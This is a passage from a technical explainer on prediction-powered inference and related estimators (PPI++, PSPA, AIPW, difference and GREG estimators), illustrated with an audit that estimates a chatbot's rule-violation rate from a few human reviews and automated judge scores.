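T is zero for Gaussian data, so the estimate is unbiased. Both judges in the audit flag fewer than half of the answers, which makes T positive and the estimate too low on average. This happens because the estimated covariance tends to be too large when the labelled sample contains unusually many flagged answers and too small when it contains unusually few. PPI++ therefore tends to lower the estimate too much in the first case and raise it too little in the second.

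With 20 labels, the bias is −0.4 percentage points for judge B and −1.6 points for judge A, whose weight is larger. The standard error of the labels-only estimate at n = 20 is 8.9 points, so even judge A's bias is a minor part of the total error. Judge A's bias also shrinks faster than the standard error, to −0.16 points at n = 200.

The interval is a bigger problem. The usual formula treats λ̂ as if the auditor had fixed it beforehand. With an unlimited unlabelled sample, substituting the estimated quantities into the variance formula gives

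Estimated variance = (estimated Var(Y) − (estimated Cov(Y, f))²/Var(f)) / n

The subtracted term is a square, so the interval is always narrower than the labels-only interval unless the estimated covariance is exactly zero. In a small sample, even random scores will show some correlation with the human labels. λ̂ is fitted to this chance correlation, and the formula includes the result as if it were a real reduction in variance.

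With a useless judge, Gaussian scores and n = 20 labels, the true variance of the single-sample estimate is 1 + 1/(n − 1) times the labels-only variance, or 5.3% higher, but the estimated variance is on average 5.3% lower than the labels-only variance. The auditor would see a narrower interval and conclude that the judge had helped, when it had made the estimate less precise.

The algorithm in the previous section computes the standard error slightly differently, from the spread of Y − λ̂f in the labelled sample. Mani and colleagues show that this version also gives a narrower interval as long as the variance of the scores in the labelled sample is less than twice their variance in the whole pool. This is always true in the audit, because the variance of 20 yes/no scores can't exceed 0.263, and twice the pool variance is 0.36 for judge A and 0.42 for judge B.

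An auditor therefore can't tell from the widths of the two intervals whether tuning helped, because the tuned one is narrower either way.

### The AlphaFold experiment

Mani and colleagues tested their results on the AlphaFold data from the original PPI experiments, where both the labels and the predictions are yes/no. They treated the average over the full dataset as the truth and simulated 50,000 draws for each setting, with n below 50 and the remaining items as the unlabelled sample. AlphaFold's predictions have a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. They also created weaker judges by choosing how often each one labels positives and negatives correctly.

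Even with a correlation of 0.81, tuning reduced the mean squared error only once there were about 10 labels for the single-sample version and about 20 for the cross-fitted version. On the galaxy images, the thresholds were 6 and 12. According to an appendix, sample splitting used 2n labelled items, so the cross-fitted figures may count the labels in each half rather than the total. For every weaker judge with some correlation, tuning beat the labels-only estimate once n was large enough.

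By the Gaussian rule, a correlation of 0.81 should be enough with 4 or more labels, or 8 or more with cross-fitting. This is too optimistic here because the rule doesn't account for how unstable a covariance is when one of two outcomes is uncommon. Suppose that 10% of answers are violations and the judge always agrees with the reviewers. The right weight is 1, but PPI++ divides a covariance from the labelled sample by a variance from the whole pool, so its estimate λ̂ varies with the number of violations in the sample. With 20 labels, λ̂ is 0 if the sample includes no violations, 1.05 if it includes two, and 1.87 if it includes four.

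In the exact formula, this instability appears in S and T. For yes/no data, both are zero when half of the items are positive and large relative to the variances when positives are rare. Consider a judge that has a correlation of 0.81 with the reviewers and flags answers at the same rate as they do. At a rate of 50%, cross-fitted tuning helps once there are 6 labels. At 10%, it doesn't help until there are 34, and with 20 labels it raises the variance by 44%, four times as much as it would with a useless judge. A safety audit is likely to be closer to the 10% case, since violations are usually rare.

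If the auditor divided by the variance of the labelled scores instead, the perfect judge's weight would be exactly 1 in any sample with at least one violation and one acceptable answer. The auditor would lose the more precise pooled estimate of Var(f), but the errors in the numerator and denominator would partly cancel. This may be another reason the estimator of van der Laan and van der Laan, which relies more on the labelled sample for Var(f), did well in their comparison.

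The experiment also confirmed that single-sample intervals are too narrow. With AlphaFold's predictions and 20 labels, they contained the true value in 87% of draws. Mani and colleagues don't state the nominal level in their text, but the shortfall would be 3 points if it was 90% and 8 if it was 95%. The labels-only and cross-fitted intervals both had higher coverage. When the researchers reduced the correlation to 0.48 by adding noise to the predictions, the cross-fitted interval widened enough to match the labels-only interval's coverage, but the single-sample interval again fell short.

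### Cross-fitting the weight

Cross-fitting removes the bias and, in these experiments, brought coverage back to the labels-only level. It does not correct the poor coverage that the labels-only interval can have at small n. Nelson recommended the same kind of splitting for control variates in 1990.

Cross-fitting makes the weight noisier, because each λ̂ comes from only half of the labels. In the Gaussian case, a useless judge with 20 labels raises the variance by 11.1% with cross-fitting and by 5.3% without. In the AlphaFold experiment too, the single-sample version usually had the lower mean squared error, despite its bias. An auditor who needs only a point estimate may therefore prefer the single-sample version, while one who must report an interval has good reason to cross-fit. With ten folds instead of two, each weight would come from 90% of the labels, but the exact variance formula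 covers only two folds.

### Fixing the weight in advance

An auditor who chooses λ before seeing any labels avoids the loss altogether. Chance correlation also no longer counts as a gain in the ordinary interval. But choosing λ this way requires knowing something about the judge.

Mani and colleagues suggest using such knowledge to set plausible ranges for the share of answers that the judge flags, the violation rate among flagged answers, and the share of acceptable answers among those it passes. From these three quantities and n, the auditor can compute which of the labels-only estimate, PPI and cross-fitted PPI++ has the lowest variance across the ranges. In their illustration, no method has the lowest variance throughout at n = 20, but PPI++ does at n = 50. They stress that their method can't pick the best estimator without some assumption about the judge.

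For judge A with an unlimited unlabelled sample, PPI reduces the variance by 26% at every n. The cross-fitted weight reduces it by only 17% at n = 20, and does better than PPI only above about 30 labels. PPI's weight of 1 is too large for judge A, but when labels are this few it still works better than an estimated weight.

The auditor can also fix the weight at a value other than 0 or 1. Any fixed weight between 0 and 2λ* reduces the variance. A weight of 0.3 falls in that range for both judge A and judge B, and reduces the variance by 32% for one and 3% for the other, even at n = 20. That makes it a cautious choice when the auditor can't tell which of the two the new judge will resemble. The risk is that the new judge is worse than both. If it flagged 30% of answers at random, a fixed weight of 0.3 would raise the variance by about 12%, and collecting more labels would not shrink that percentage.

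### Shrinking the fitted weight

Eyre and Madras interpret λ̂ as a regression coefficient. Because least-squares slopes vary widely in small samples, they propose two estimators that use more robust regression methods and are designed to have lower variance when labels are few.

A common way to stabilize a regression is to shrink the fitted slope towards zero. The effect is easy to calculate for the crudest version, in which the auditor cross-fits λ̂ and then halves it. (This is an illustration, not one of Eyre and Madras's estimators.)

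| Weight | Judge A, n = 20 | Judge A, n = 200 | Judge B, n = 20 | Judge B, n = 200 | Random judge, n = 20 | Random judge, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitted | −17.3% | −40.6% | +9.1% | −3.5% | +11.1% | +1.0% |
| Cross-fitted, then halved | −25.8% | −31.6% | −0.1% | −3.3% | +2.8% | +0.3% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | −31.7% | −31.7% | −3.2% | −3.2% | +11.8% | +11.8% |
| Fixed at 1 (PPI) | −26.0% | −26.0% | +81.3% | +81.3% | +131.3% | +131.3% |

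(Change in variance compared with the labels-only estimate, for an unlimited unlabelled sample. The random judge flags 30% of answers.)

At n = 20, halving the weight helps with all three judges, because most of the error at this sample size comes from noise and halving cuts the variance of λ̂ to a quarter. At n = 200, the weight is already accurate, and halving it loses about a fifth of the reduction that judge A could provide. A sensible method would therefore shrink the weight less as n grows. How much to shrink it at a given n depends on the judge's true quality, so the auditor again needs either a prior belief or more labels.

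### Bayesian and bootstrap versions

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the central limit theorem with Bayesian inference. The method assigns the average judge score and the average error Y − f each a probability distribution given the data. It draws 10,000 values of each, adds them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the sums as a credible interval. Under the assumed prior, this interval contains θ with 95% probability. The framework also has a power-tuned version.

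Bayesian inference alone does not solve the problem of few labels. Hofer and colleagues use weak priors, which add almost no information about the judge, and report intervals for basic PPI that are virtually identical to the classical ones. A prior that described how good the judge was likely to be could stabilize the weight, much as shrinkage does, but it would mislead the auditor if the judge were unusually bad. The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage for yes/no data. Hofer and colleagues put a Beta prior on the proportion, so its interval keeps some width even when the reviewers find no violations.

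The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, draws new labelled and unlabelled samples from the existing ones, with replacement, and recomputes the PPI estimate each time. The middle 90% of, say, 1,000 such estimates form a 90% interval. The power-tuned version runs the bootstrap twice:

1. In the first run, compute the averages of Y and f in each resample. Divide the covariance of the two labelled averages by the sum of the variances of the labelled and unlabelled averages of f. This gives λ̂.
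2. In the second run, compute the weighted estimate in each resample with this λ̂, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

The tuned bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for quantities without a convenient variance formula, such as a correlation coefficient. Its main drawback is the extra computing time. Zrnic compared it with tuned PPI on the galaxy and AlphaFold data, over 100 random splits at a 90% level, and found intervals of similar width.

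For an audit with few labels, similar width is not reassuring, because the second run keeps λ̂ fixed and its interval, like the usual formula's, leaves out the uncertainty in the weight. Refitting λ̂ in every resample would include some of that uncertainty, with little extra computation for a mean. But this would still fail if the reviewers found no violations among 20 answers. No resample would contain any violations either, so every fitted weight would be zero and the interval would again be the single point 0%.

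## Regression coefficients and other targets with several parameters

Besides the overall violation rate, the auditor may want to know whether jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a chatbot's rules, lead to more violations than ordinary prompts. A regression answers this by estimating a baseline rate and a difference together. PPI++ handles such targets by applying the weight λ to a loss function instead of an average. But it uses the same λ for every estimate, so the judge can improve one and worsen another.

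### From averages to losses

Suppose half the prompts in the pool are jailbreaks, with a violation rate of 30%, and the rest are ordinary, with a rate of 10%. Let x be 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for an ordinary prompt. A linear regression of Y on x then has a baseline of 10% and a difference of 20 points. If Judge A has its usual error rates on both types, it flags 31% of the answers to jailbreaks and 17% of the others. A regression that used only the judge's scores in place of Y would therefore give a difference of 14 points.

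A loss function measures how badly a candidate value of θ fits one item, and the target is the θ with the smallest average loss over the pool. The loss (Y − θ)² gives the mean. The loss (Y − baseline − difference × x)² gives the two regression coefficients. PPI++ minimizes a weighted loss:

Weighted loss = average loss of the n human labels + λ × (average loss of the N unlabelled judge scores − average loss of the n labelled judge scores)

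For a mean, this gives the same weighted estimate as before, and for any target the weighted loss is likewise unbiased at every fixed λ.

Original PPI instead tested candidate values of θ one by one and kept those it could not reject. Means and linear regression have shortcuts, but logistic regression needs a grid of candidates, which becomes impractical beyond two or three coefficients. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, at λ = 1, the faster method gives asymptotically equivalent confidence sets.

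### Gradients in place of labels

The gradient of the loss, its slope with respect to θ, takes over the role that Y and f had for a mean. In linear regression, an item's gradient is its residual (the label minus the fitted value) multiplied by its features, apart from a constant. Write g(Y) for the gradient with the human label and g(f) for the gradient with the judge score in its place, both at the true θ. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of average second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the PPI++ estimate is

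H⁻¹ [Cov(g(Y) − λg(f)) + rλ² Cov(g(f))] H⁻¹ / n

For a single coefficient, let u be its entry in H⁻¹g(Y) and v its entry in H⁻¹g(f). The coefficient's variance is then [Var(u − λv) + rλ²Var(v)]/n, which is the formula for a mean with u and v in place of Y and f.

For the difference between prompt types, judge A has Var(u) = 0.60, Var(v) = 0.7164 and Cov(u, v) = 0.42. The best weight for this coefficient is 0.42/(1.02 × 0.7164) = 0.57. With 200 reviews, this weight reduces the standard error from 5.5 to 4.2 points.

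When there are several coefficients, PPI++ minimizes the sum of their variances:

λ* = (sum of Cov(u, v) over the coefficients) / ((1 + r) × sum of Var(v) over the coefficients)

The algorithm is as follows.

1. Compute a preliminary estimate of θ with any fixed weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary regression on the human labels.
2. At this estimate, compute the gradients and the Hessian, and use them to estimate λ*.
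3. Minimize the weighted loss with the estimated weight λ̂.
4. Recompute the gradients and the Hessian at the new estimate, and insert them into the covariance formula.
5. Form each coefficient's interval from its standard error, as for a mean.

The coverage guarantee is again asymptotic. It requires the same conditions as for a mean, plus a sufficiently smooth loss and an estimate that converges to the true θ. Convexity of the weighted loss ensures this convergence under mild conditions.

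### Weights outside the range from 0 to 1

The range from 0 to 1 matters because it keeps the weighted loss convex, or bowl-shaped, for many common regressions. Generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, have a loss of the form

−y × (θ·x) + ψ(θ·x)

where θ·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients and ψ is a convex function. The label appears only in the first term, which is linear in θ and so can't affect convexity. In the weighted loss, the ψ terms add up to

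(1 − λ) × (average of ψ over the labelled items) + λ × (average of ψ over the unlabelled items)

The sum is convex when λ is between 0 and 1, because neither multiplier is negative. If λ is 1.5, the first multiplier is −0.5 and the sum may not be convex. In large samples the two averages nearly agree, so the loss is usually still convex near the minimum, but this is not guaranteed at a given n.

Clipping λ̂ avoids the problem but can lose precision, as it does for a mean. The one-step estimator keeps the unclipped weight. It starts from an estimate with a fixed λ between 0 and 1, such as the labels-only estimate, and takes one step of Newton's method on the weighted loss:

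New estimate = old estimate − (Hessian of the weighted loss)⁻¹ × (gradient of the weighted loss)

The starting estimate has an error of order 1/√n. After one step, the further error is only about 1/n, which is negligible compared with the standard error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the result has the same asymptotic distribution as an estimate with the optimal weight. In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so one step gives the exact solution.

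### How a shared weight can make a coefficient worse

Angelopoulos and colleagues write that PPI++ with the optimal weight "(asymptotically) dominates classical inference". Their derivation shows this only for the sum of the variances.

Suppose that reviewers rate the harm in each answer on a numerical scale, and the auditor wants the mean rating for jailbreaks and for ordinary prompts. Within each type, human ratings and judge scores both have a variance of 1. The judge's developers tuned it on jailbreaks, where its covariance with the reviewers is 0.9. On ordinary prompts the covariance is 0. With an unlimited unlabelled sample, the shared weight is λ = (0.9 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.45, and the variances relative to labels only are:

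- jailbreaks: 1 − 2 × 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45² = 0.39
- ordinary prompts: 1 − 2 × 0.45 × 0 + 0.45² = 1.20

The sum falls from 2 to about 1.6, but the estimate for ordinary prompts has 20% more variance than it would without the judge. Unlike the loss from estimating λ, this increase doesn't shrink with more labels, because PPI++ converges to a weight of 0.45.

The shared weight is an average of the coefficients' own best weights, weighted by Var(v). As with a mean, a coefficient is estimated less precisely than from the labeled data alone if its best weight is less than half the shared one. Here, that would happen to the mean for ordinary prompts at any covariance below 0.3.

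The sum of the variances also depends on the units. If the auditor recorded the ratings for ordinary prompts on a scale ten times as large, λ would drop to 0.009 and the jailbreak estimate would gain almost no precision. The same can happen in a regression if the auditor measures prompt length in thousands of words rather than words.

An auditor who needs only one coefficient can choose the λ that minimizes its variance. Angelopoulos and colleagues also mention minimizing the largest variance instead of the sum. In the example, this would set λ to 0, which avoids raising the variance for ordinary prompts but gives up the entire reduction for jailbreaks.

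### A separate weight for each equation

At the minimum of a loss, every component of its gradient is zero, so estimating d coefficients means solving d equations. Miao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-lean and data-adaptive post-prediction inference*, give each equation its own weight. They call the method post-prediction adaptive inference, or PSPA. For each coefficient, the weight is

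λ = Cov(u, v) / ((1 + r)Var(v))

The algorithm estimates these weights, caps each at 1, and takes one Newton step from the labels-only estimate. In the example with two means, the weights are 0.9 and 0, and the variances are 0.19 and 1.00.

Miao and colleagues state that these weights minimize the asymptotic variance of every coefficient separately, so that none can have a higher variance than it would with labels alone. In their proof, they assume that a coefficient's variance depends only on its own weight. This is true if H is diagonal, as it is for separate means or for a linear regression on uncorrelated features with mean zero. In most regressions H is not diagonal, so each coefficient depends on several equations and therefore on several weights.

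The judge tuned on jailbreaks gives a counterexample. Suppose its average score is right for both prompt types, and the auditor estimates the baseline (the mean for ordinary prompts) and the difference between the two means, instead of the two means separately. The first equation involves all answers, and the second involves only answers to jailbreaks. PSPA's formula gives these equations weights of 0 and 0.45. Solving for the baseline in effect subtracts the second equation from the first, which leaves 0.45 times the noise in the judge's jailbreak scores. This noise raises the baseline's variance by 20%, although the baseline's nominal weight is 0. PPI++, which uses a weight of 0.30 for both equations, raises the variance by 9%.

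Miao and colleagues' linear-regression simulations used independent features with mean zero, so their guarantee applies there. With 500 labelled items and between 500 and 10,000 unlabelled ones, coverage was close to 95%, and PSPA's intervals were narrower than those of PPI++. They also regressed bone density on six variables in the UK Biobank, a large British health database in which only 10% of participants have the relevant scan. An algorithm predicted the other values. Relative to labels only, the standard errors were:

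- 36% to 56% larger with PPI
- 6% to 8% smaller with PPI++
- 8% to 11% smaller with PSPA

Every coefficient improved under both tuned methods, so neither a shared weight nor PSPA's weights caused a loss on this dataset.

### Weighting the estimates instead

Weights no longer spill over between coefficients if they multiply finished estimates rather than equations. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call this approach predict-then-debias. It needs only ordinary regression software:

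1. Regress the human labels on the features in the labelled sample.
2. Run the same regression with judge scores in the labelled sample.
3. Run it again with judge scores in the unlabelled sample.
4. Add Ω × (coefficients from step 3 − coefficients from step 2) to the coefficients from step 1.

Both judge regressions converge to the same value, which may be wrong (14 points for judge A), so their difference converges to zero. Ω is a d × d matrix of weights. The matrix with the smallest asymptotic variance has the same form as λ* for a mean:

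Ω = Cov(step 1, step 2) × [Var(step 2) + Var(step 3)]⁻¹

The variance of a coefficient depends only on its own row of Ω, so this matrix minimizes all the variances at once. Kluger and colleagues prove that asymptotically no coefficient has a larger variance than it would using labels only. A diagonal Ω has one weight per coefficient, equal to the covariance of that coefficient's step 1 and step 2 estimates divided by the sum of its step 2 and step 3 variances. The same guarantee holds for a diagonal Ω, because a weight of 0 is always allowed and gives the labels-only estimate.

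For the judge tuned on jailbreaks, the asymptotic variances relative to labels only are:

| Method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPI++, one shared weight | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| PSPA, one weight per equation | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Diagonal Ω | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Full Ω | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The full matrix gains more than the diagonal one because it can combine the judge's baseline and difference. Here, that means using the judge for jailbreaks and ignoring it for ordinary prompts.

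*Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends nearly the same estimator, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2000 for studies with a small validation sample. Its third step uses all n + N judge scores instead of only the unlabelled ones. With random sampling and optimal matrices, the two versions have the same asymptotic variance. Gronsbell and colleagues prove that the Chen and Chen version has the lowest asymptotic variance of any estimator of this form.

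They also determine when PPI itself beats labels only. PPI improves every coefficient, and every weighted sum of coefficients, exactly when the matrix

2E[g(Y)g(f)ᵀ] − Var(g(f))

is positive definite, which is the matrix version of requiring a positive number. For a mean, this reduces to the familiar condition that Var(f) is less than 2 Cov(Y, f). (Their version of PPI averages the judge scores over all items, which is why r does not appear.) For a single coefficient, the condition is 2Cov(u, v) > Var(v). Judge A meets it for the difference between prompt types, with 0.84 against 0.72.

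### What makes a judge useful for a regression

Gronsbell and colleagues show that, in a linear regression with constant error variance, their estimator reduces the variance of every estimated coefficient by a fraction (1 − π)ρ². Here ρ is the correlation between the residuals from regressing the human labels on the features and the residuals from regressing the judge scores on the same features. A judge is therefore useful for comparing prompt types only if its scores help distinguish violations from acceptable answers within a type. A judge that flagged every answer to a jailbreak and no others would have a correlation of 0.25 with violations in the audit, slightly higher than judge B's 0.22, but it would not reduce the variance of the estimated difference between prompt types.

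PPI++ measures the judge's residuals from the human regression line, so if the judge consistently scores one prompt type too high, the offset adds noise. Comparing two judge regressions removes the offset. For judge A, the squared correlation between u and v is 0.41 with either approach. If judge A added 0.5 to its score for every answer to a jailbreak, the squared correlation would fall to 0.28 with PPI++ but stay at 0.41 with the two judge regressions.

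This advantage isn't universal, and Kluger and colleagues give examples in which PPI++ has the lower variance. *Prediction De-Correlated Inference* (Gan, Liang and Zou, 2023) extends PPI++ by using a full matrix of weights in the equations, which gives the lowest variance possible among estimators that weight the equations this way. Gronsbell and colleagues prove that their estimator is at least as precise for generalized linear models if both the human labels and the judge scores follow the assumed model. The proof doesn't cover a logistic regression in which a yes/no judge makes errors at fixed rates, which could easily arise in a safety audit.

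In Gronsbell and colleagues' application, only 288 of 5,397 South Asian participants in the UK Biobank had a scan measuring abdominal fat. The researchers predicted the missing values with models trained on White British participants, then regressed fat mass on age, sex and body mass index. With a weak prediction model, PPI's standard errors were at least 35% larger than those from labels only. For the body mass index coefficient, using the full matrix in the equations reduced the standard error by 13%, and the researchers' own estimator reduced it by 22%.

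Kluger and colleagues ran seven experiments with 500 simulations each, mostly on satellite and census data. In several, the model predicted features rather than outcomes, and PPI++'s loss can then be non-convex even with λ between 0 and 1. With a diagonal Ω, the intervals were consistently narrower than those from labels only. Coverage was close to the 90% target or slightly above it. The labelled samples averaged 500 to 1,000 items, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform in an audit with 50 reviews.

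### What richer tuning costs

For d coefficients, PPI++ estimates one weight, while a diagonal matrix requires d and a full matrix requires d², all from the same n human labels. Estimating these weights adds variance, which is easiest to calculate when the judge is useless. Suppose that the auditor estimates five means from Gaussian ratings that are independent of each other and of the judge's scores, with an unlimited unlabelled sample. If a mean uses q separately fitted weights, its variance is 1 + q/(n − 1) times the labels-only variance. A single weight shared by all five means is less noisy, so the factor is only 1 + 1/(5(n − 1)).

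| Human labels (n) | One shared weight | Diagonal matrix | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.1% | +5.3% | +26.3% |
| 50 | +0.4% | +2.0% | +10.2% |
| 200 | +0.1% | +0.5% | +2.5% |

(Increase in the variance of each mean compared with labels only.)

As with a single mean, the usual variance formula would on average report a decrease as large as the true increase. With 20 labels and a full matrix, the auditor would see a variance 26% below the labels-only variance when the true variance was 26% above it. In the abdominal fat study, which had 288 labels and four coefficients including an intercept, the same calculation gives an effect of about 1.4% of the variance, too small to explain the reported gains.

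Kluger and colleagues use a diagonal matrix in their main experiments and warn that a full one can be unstable in small samples. Gronsbell and colleagues also suggest a single weight or a diagonal matrix when labels are limited, although this loses some asymptotic precision.

The total number of labels can be misleading if a feature is rare. If only 10% of prompts were jailbreaks, about 20 of 200 randomly chosen reviews would be of answers to jailbreaks, and the auditor would have to decide from those 20 how far to trust the judge on jailbreaks.

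## Augmented inverse-probability weighting and the efficiency bound

The methods described so far multiply the judge's contribution by one or more weights and differ mainly in how they choose those weights. Some other use of the same data might give a more precise estimate. Statisticians working on missing data studied this problem long before PPI. Their standard estimator, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), is the weighted estimate with one particular λ, and their theory gives the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can reach.

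### The audit as a missing-data problem

The auditor's two samples can be treated as a single dataset of n + N = 10,200 answers in which 10,000 human labels are missing. Let D be 1 if an answer has a human label and 0 if it doesn't. Because the auditor picks answers for review at random, every answer has the same probability π = 200/10,200 = 1/51 of getting a label.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each labelled answer 1/π times to make up for the similar answers that nobody reviewed. The estimate is the average of DY/π over all 10,200 answers. In the audit outcome used earlier, each of the 43 violations counts 51 times. That makes 2,193 violations among 10,200 answers, or 21.5%, the same as the labels-only estimate.

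The augmentation is an extra term that brings in the judge:

AIPW estimate = average over all n + N items of [DY/π − (D − π)f/π]

D − π is zero on average, and the random choice of answers for review has nothing to do with their scores. The extra term therefore has expectation zero for any judge and affects only the variance. In the audit, a labelled answer contributes 51Y − 50f and an unlabelled answer contributes f. After regrouping, each item contributes f + D(Y − f)/π, which gives a more familiar form:

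AIPW estimate = (average of f over all n + N items) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled items)

*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) traces this approach to a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. They were mainly concerned with missing covariates, but their theory also covers missing outcomes. Biostatisticians call a cheap substitute for an expensive outcome a surrogate. One early example was the peak blood level of a cardiac enzyme, which stood in for the damage a heart attack does to heart muscle. In the audit, the judge score is the surrogate.

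### PPI, AIPW and PPI++ on one scale

PPI averages f over the unlabelled items only, while AIPW averages it over all items. The average over all items equals π times the labelled average plus 1 − π times the unlabelled average. Substituting this into the AIPW estimate and collecting terms gives

AIPW estimate = labels-only estimate + (1 − π) × (average of f over the unlabelled items − average of f over the labelled items)

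AIPW is the weighted estimate with λ = 1 − π, which equals N/(n + N), or 1/(1 + r). Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same identity in *PPI++*. In the audit, the weight is 0.98 for AIPW and 1 for PPI. PPI++ searches over all weights, so both are among its candidates.

Van der Laan and van der Laan measure weights relative to AIPW, so AIPW has a weight of 1 and PPI has a weight of 1 + r. On their scale, the best weight is the regression slope, without the factor 1 + r.

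The name "PPI" can be confusing, because several papers use it for the version that averages over all items, which is AIPW. Tuning removes the difference in large samples, as Song and colleagues note, but without it the two versions can differ a lot. Inserting λ = 1/(1 + r) into the earlier variance formula gives

Variance of AIPW = [πVar(Y) + (1 − π)Var(Y − f)] / n

AIPW therefore has lower variance than the labels-only estimate exactly when Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), whatever the size of the unlabelled sample. For judge A, Var(Y − f) is 0.1184 and Var(Y) is 0.16, so AIPW reduces the variance with any number of unlabelled answers, whereas PPI needed about 880 to do so. For judge B, Var(Y − f) is 0.29, so AIPW always increases the variance.

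The difference between PPI and AIPW is clearest when the judge always agrees with the reviewers and the two samples are the same size. Suppose the auditor has 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled answers. Every Y − f is zero, so the PPI estimate is just the average of the 200 unlabelled scores. Its variance is 0.16/200 = 0.00080, the same as with the human labels alone. AIPW averages all 400 answers, so its variance is half as large, at 0.00040. With fewer than 200 unlabelled answers, PPI would do worse than the human labels alone, even though the judge never makes a mistake. With 10,000 unlabelled answers, the variance of PPI would be only 2% higher than that of AIPW.

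### Survey sampling and the dispute over novelty

Survey statisticians arrived at the same formulas from a different starting point. They have a complete list of households, for example, with census information about each, and they interview a random sample. A prediction from the census information corresponds to the judge score. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the difference estimator to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, and identifies PPI++ with the generalized regression (GREG) estimator. Since the list includes the sampled households, the difference estimator averages predictions over all of them, which makes it AIPW in the terms used here. PPI++ and GREG can differ when labels are few, because GREG takes its weight from a regression in the labelled sample, while PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes an estimated variance.

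The survey tradition also uses a different target, the violation rate among the 10,200 answers themselves. It treats these answers as fixed, so the only randomness is in which ones the reviewers see. The variance of AIPW is then (1 − π)Var(Y − f)/n, which leaves out the variance from drawing the 10,200 answers from a wider pool. In the example with a perfect judge and 400 answers, this variance is zero because the auditor knows the label of every answer. The violation rate in the wider pool is still uncertain, with a standard error of 2 points. Mozer argues that researchers should choose between the two targets deliberately. An auditor reporting on one fixed log of conversations needs the survey variance, while one who wants to know how the chatbot behaves in general needs the larger variance.

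Mozer also warns against using one pooled correction to compare groups. Judge A flags 31% of the answers to jailbreaks and 17% of the answers to ordinary prompts, and its average correction over all answers is −4 points. Applying this correction to both groups gives rates of 27% and 13%, a difference of 14 points instead of the true 20. More reviews would not remove this bias. Survey statisticians would routinely correct each group separately, by −1 and −7 points, which gives rates of 30% and 10% and the correct difference. PPI's own regression method also allows for different errors in the two groups, so the warning applies to the pooled correction and not to PPI in general.

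Van der Laan and van der Laan make a similar argument from the perspective of missing data. They describe PPI as AIPW with a rescaled score, and power tuning as an instance of "empirical efficiency maximization", which Rubin and van der Laan proposed in 2008. That method picks the adjustment with the smallest estimated variance from a family of candidates. They add that PPI's main advantage, valid inference with any judge, is a known property of AIPW when the labelling probability is known. The same mathematics applies to randomized trials, where researchers use predictions from historical data to get more precise estimates from a small trial.

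Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection to AIPW but say their emphasis is different. In the AIPW tradition, f is usually the analyst's own estimate of the average human label given everything known about an item. *PPI++* treats f as "an unknown black box" and requires no knowledge of how it was trained. Their remark that survey methods do not use machine learning is too strong, since survey statisticians have used random forests and other flexible models to make their predictions. Mozer credits PPI with an explicit tuning parameter, accessible software and a wider range of targets, though for an auditor who wants a single violation rate, the estimator is clearly an old one.

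### What "semiparametrically efficient" means

An estimator is efficient if no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. "Semiparametric" means that the target is a specific number, such as a violation rate, while everything else about the data can take any form. The auditor therefore doesn't have to assume a formula for how the text of an answer affects its chance of breaking the rule.

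The efficiency bound is the smallest large-sample variance that a regular estimator can have. An estimator is regular if its large-sample error has the same distribution when the truth shifts slightly. This restriction is needed to exclude rules such as always outputting 20%, which has zero variance and happens to be exactly right in this audit but would be wrong if the true rate were 21%.

Suppose the auditor had a correct formula for the data with one unknown number in it. Classical statistics gives the smallest possible variance for estimating the violation rate under that formula. Many such formulas are compatible with the truth, and this minimum variance is larger for some than for others. An auditor with no formula can't do better than one with the least helpful formula, so the efficiency bound is the largest of these minimum variances.

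### The bound for a mean

Let X stand for everything the auditor knows about an answer, including its full text. E[Y|X] is then the average human label for answers with that content, or the probability that a reviewer would find a violation. The variance of the human labels splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Var(E[Y|X]) is the variance explained by differences in content, and E[Var(Y|X)] is the unexplained variance among answers with the same content, which can arise, for example, when reviewers disagree about borderline cases.

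An auditor who knew E[Y|X] could calculate it for all n + N answers, so the explained part would contribute only Var(E[Y|X])/(n + N) to the variance of the estimate. The unexplained part is visible only where there is a human label, so it contributes E[Var(Y|X)]/n. Since 1/(n + N) equals π/n, the sum is

Efficiency bound = [π·Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]] / n

(Papers usually omit the division by n and give the bound for n times the variance.) The labels-only variance has the same two parts but without the factor π. Automated scores can at most shrink the explained part by this factor.

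Suppose a reviewer would find a violation with 90% probability in the worst-looking 20% of answers, and with 2.5% probability in the rest. The overall violation rate is still 20%. The explained part of the variance is 0.1225 and the unexplained part is 0.0375. With 200 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the bound is (0.0024 + 0.0375)/200 = 0.00020, which is about the variance of an estimate from 800 human reviews without a judge. Scoring more answers would barely reduce the bound, because nearly all of it comes from the unpredictability of the reviewers' verdicts.

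### The cost of an imperfect score

AIPW reaches the bound if the score f equals E[Y|X]. With any other fixed score, it has an

Excess variance = (1 − π)·Var(f − E[Y|X]) / n

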